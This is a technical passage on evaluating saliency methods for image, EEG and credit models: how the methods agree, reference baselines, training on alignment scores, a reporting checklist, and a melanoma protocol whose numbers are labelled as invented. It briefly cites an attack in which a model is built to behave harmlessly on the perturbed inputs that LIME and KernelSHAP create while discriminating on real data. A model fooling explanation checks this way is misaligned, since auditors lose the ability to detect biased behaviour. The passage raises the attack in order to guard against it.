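Grad-CAM variants are unlikely to make independent errors, because they usually start from the same kind of feature maps and many differ mainly in how they weight those maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) explains that Grad-CAM++, for instance, changes the weighting rule. If the feature maps are too coarse for a small object, the heatmap from every variant that uses them will tend to spread onto the background and lower the score, so testing five variants may provide little more evidence than testing one.

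*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found a similar pattern among 12 methods that trace a language model's output to examples in its training data. The methods agreed strongly within each of four families and less across them.

Choosing one gradient-based and one model-agnostic method doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. The plain gradient and occlusion both missed the dog's ears, for the same reason. A better approach is to measure the dependence on models with and without a planted shortcut. If two methods each wrongly give low scores to 30% of the models without the shortcut, independent errors would make both scores low for about 9% of those models. A figure close to 30% would mean the methods fail on mostly the same models.

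### Agreement in EEG models and credit scoring

*EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) compared six saliency methods on large networks that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For each method, Ma and Wang averaged each channel's importance over many correctly classified recordings and ranked the channels. They then correlated the rankings from different methods. They also masked one channel at a time to check whether higher-ranked channels had a larger effect on the output. The table shows some of their results for abnormal recordings.

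| Network | Method | Correlation with other methods | Correlation with masking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | Integrated gradients | 0.872 | 0.979 |
| CBraMod | KernelSHAP | 0.872 | 0.956 |
| LaBraM | Integrated gradients | 0.176 | 0.551 |
| LaBraM | KernelSHAP | 0.202 | 0.360 |
| BIOT | Integrated gradients | 0.624 | 0.094 |
| BIOT | KernelSHAP | 0.586 | −0.018 |

Ma and Wang interpret high agreement as a sign of robust results, which fits CBraMod well but not BIOT. On BIOT, the methods agreed fairly closely on which channels mattered, but their rankings had little relation to the effect of masking those channels. The test may partly explain this, since masking one channel has little effect if another carries the same information. Occlusion scored much higher on BIOT, at 0.762, but it works in almost the same way as the test.

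Ma and Wang's results also show how one method can distort a panel's average. When CBraMod was applied to recordings of healthy people in a depression dataset, Grad-CAM had an average correlation of −0.355 with the other five methods. The published figures imply that those five correlated with one another at about 0.97, and that including Grad-CAM cut the panel's average to 0.53. They explain that Grad-CAM was built for convolutional networks and has no direct map of channels in a transformer. Reporting the correlation for every pair would reveal the outlier that the average hides.

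In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) have users compare explanations by eye. Their interface shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME results beside if-then rules taken from the same model, a large collection of decision trees. On data about 1,000 credit applicants, the saliency methods and the rules broadly agreed on the effects of loan length and size. For applicants' other instalment plans, the three saliency methods agreed with one another, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.

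The three-to-one majority is weaker evidence than it looks, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values. But the rules can't reliably settle the disagreement, because the interface counts how many rules mention a feature, not how many applicants each rule covers. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues recommend caution about the feature and stress that agreement doesn't make a model correct or fair. Three specialists who tried the interface all thought it would help them avoid overtrusting a model, though two were unsure whether they understood why the model had made its prediction.

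### Reference points

An average IoU of 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless model and a person would score. An untrained network gives one lower reference point. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) found that convolutional networks with random weights locate objects surprisingly well, with little variation between sets of weights. A model can therefore have a respectable alignment score before any training.

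*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) found that XRAI was the best method at locating disease on chest X-rays. But after the researchers randomised all the network's weights, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than maps of two different X-rays typically resembled each other. Some of XRAI's success may therefore have depended little on what the network had learned.

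A fixed box in the centre shows how much of a score comes from people's habit of centring the subject in photographs. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), such a box had a localisation error of 46.3%, so it counted as correct for more than half the pictures. A box around the whole picture had an error of 59.7%. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) includes a central map and a random map as controls in its tests of saliency methods for video. For an overlap measure, the box should have the same area as the salient set, because a larger region covers more of the annotation by chance.

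Agreement between people is the upper reference point. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) estimates a lower and an upper bound for it, though the paper compares category choices rather than maps. The lower bound usually comes from comparing each person with the majority of the others, and the upper bound from comparing each person with a majority that includes them.

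The reference points can also put different saliency methods on a common scale:

(score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

A score of 0.40 rescales to 0.25 when the lower reference is 0.30 and the upper reference is 0.70. The upper reference should be the score people reach, rather than the formula's maximum. Knights divided each improvement by the distance between the starting score and 1, which understates progress if people don't reach 1. An improvement from 0.40 to 0.50 covers 17% of the distance to 1, but 33% of the distance to a human score of 0.70. Rescaling doesn't make two methods measure the same thing, so the analyst should publish the original scores too.

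### When the score becomes a training target

An alignment score is most useful as a check when nobody has trained the model to raise it. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a classifier so that its Grad-CAM maps match masks produced by a second network trained alongside it. A closer match is expected after such training, so it proves little. Their better evidence is that the classifier was more accurate than six alternatives, including on pictures from sources it had not trained on. They also found that poor masks can reduce accuracy, so training a model to match a badly chosen annotation can do harm.

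A held-out saliency method is one that the developer never uses for training, tuning or choosing between models. If the score rises under the training method but stays flat under the held-out one, the training may have changed the maps more than the model's reasoning. Fel and colleagues saw this pattern when they checked their harmonized transformer with attention rollout. Picking the best of many models by their Grad-CAM scores can have a similar but weaker effect, so the chosen model should be checked the same way.

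The held-out method must differ enough from the training method. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that training on two methods can change the maps of several others, so a gain may spread to the held-out method even if the model chooses its evidence no better. A model can also be built to deceive saliency methods. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on the unnatural inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. Holding out KernelSHAP would not expose a model built to fool LIME in this way.

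Developers also need to separate the benefit of the training method from the benefit of having annotations. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) does this by comparing its networks with others trained on the same annotations in a different form, such as altered training pictures.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use saliency scores:

1. The model, its training and the exact output explained
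2. What counts as a feature, and any processing of the map, such as absolute values or a cut
3. The baseline
4. What an absent feature means, or how the method alters inputs
5. The path or sampling plan
6. The mathematical properties that the method satisfies, such as completeness
7. The number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. The result of at least one randomisation test
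9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. Known weaknesses that could affect the result

The checklist would let another researcher reproduce a map, but users of an alignment score also need to know who made the annotation and why, which overlap measure the analyst used, the scores of the reference points, and which other saliency methods the analyst tried.

### A protocol for comparing two models

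Suppose a hospital has two equally accurate melanoma classifiers, a convolutional network (A) and a transformer (B), and wants to know which relies more on the lesion. It has 1,000 photographs with outlines drawn by dermatologists. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the decision rule. The team will call one model more reliant on the lesion only if every saliency method and a direct test favour it, by more than the uncertainty in the results.
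2. Fix the inputs and output. Both models get the same photographs, and the team explains the score for "malignant" before its conversion to a probability. It widens the outlines slightly, because cancerous cells can extend past the visible border.
3. Choose the methods. The team uses integrated gradients and occlusion, with the same baseline and patches for both models, and holds out KernelSHAP until it has settled everything else.
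4. Fix the cut and the measure. The team keeps the top 5% of pixels and calculates saliency coverage, the share that falls inside the outline. A cut at one standard deviation above the mean, as in Shared Interest, or halfway between the lowest and highest scores, as in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), could keep different amounts for the two models.
5. Do a dry run. The team trains several copies of each network with a planted ruler and several without, then counts each method's errors and how often the methods err together.
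6. Calculate the reference points, using untrained copies of both networks, a central square with 5% of the picture's area, and the pixels that another dermatologist considers most informative.
7. Score the models and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling patients, since several photographs may come from one person.
8. Run the direct test by replacing the lesion, then the surrounding skin, with at least two kinds of filling.

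The results below are invented. The last two rows give the average fall in the "malignant" score with the first filling.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Coverage, occlusion | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Coverage, KernelSHAP (held out) | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Untrained copy, integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Central square | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Another dermatologist | 0.93 | 0.93 |
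| Fall in output, lesion replaced | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Fall in output, surroundings replaced | 0.3 | 1.4 |

All three saliency methods favour B, but its lead over the central square is modest, and its design scored 0.55 without training. A barely beats the central square. In the direct test, B's performance drops much more than A's when the surroundings change. Looking only at the top 5% of pixels can miss this dependence on the surroundings if it is spread thinly over the skin.

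The team's own rule prevents it from saying that B relies more on the lesion. The team should check whether the second filling gives the same result, in case the first filling itself caused the drop in B's output, and then examine the photographs in which that output fell furthest. If the result holds, the team could report that three named saliency methods placed more of their top pixels on the lesion for B than for A, but that B's output depended more on the surrounding skin than A's did.
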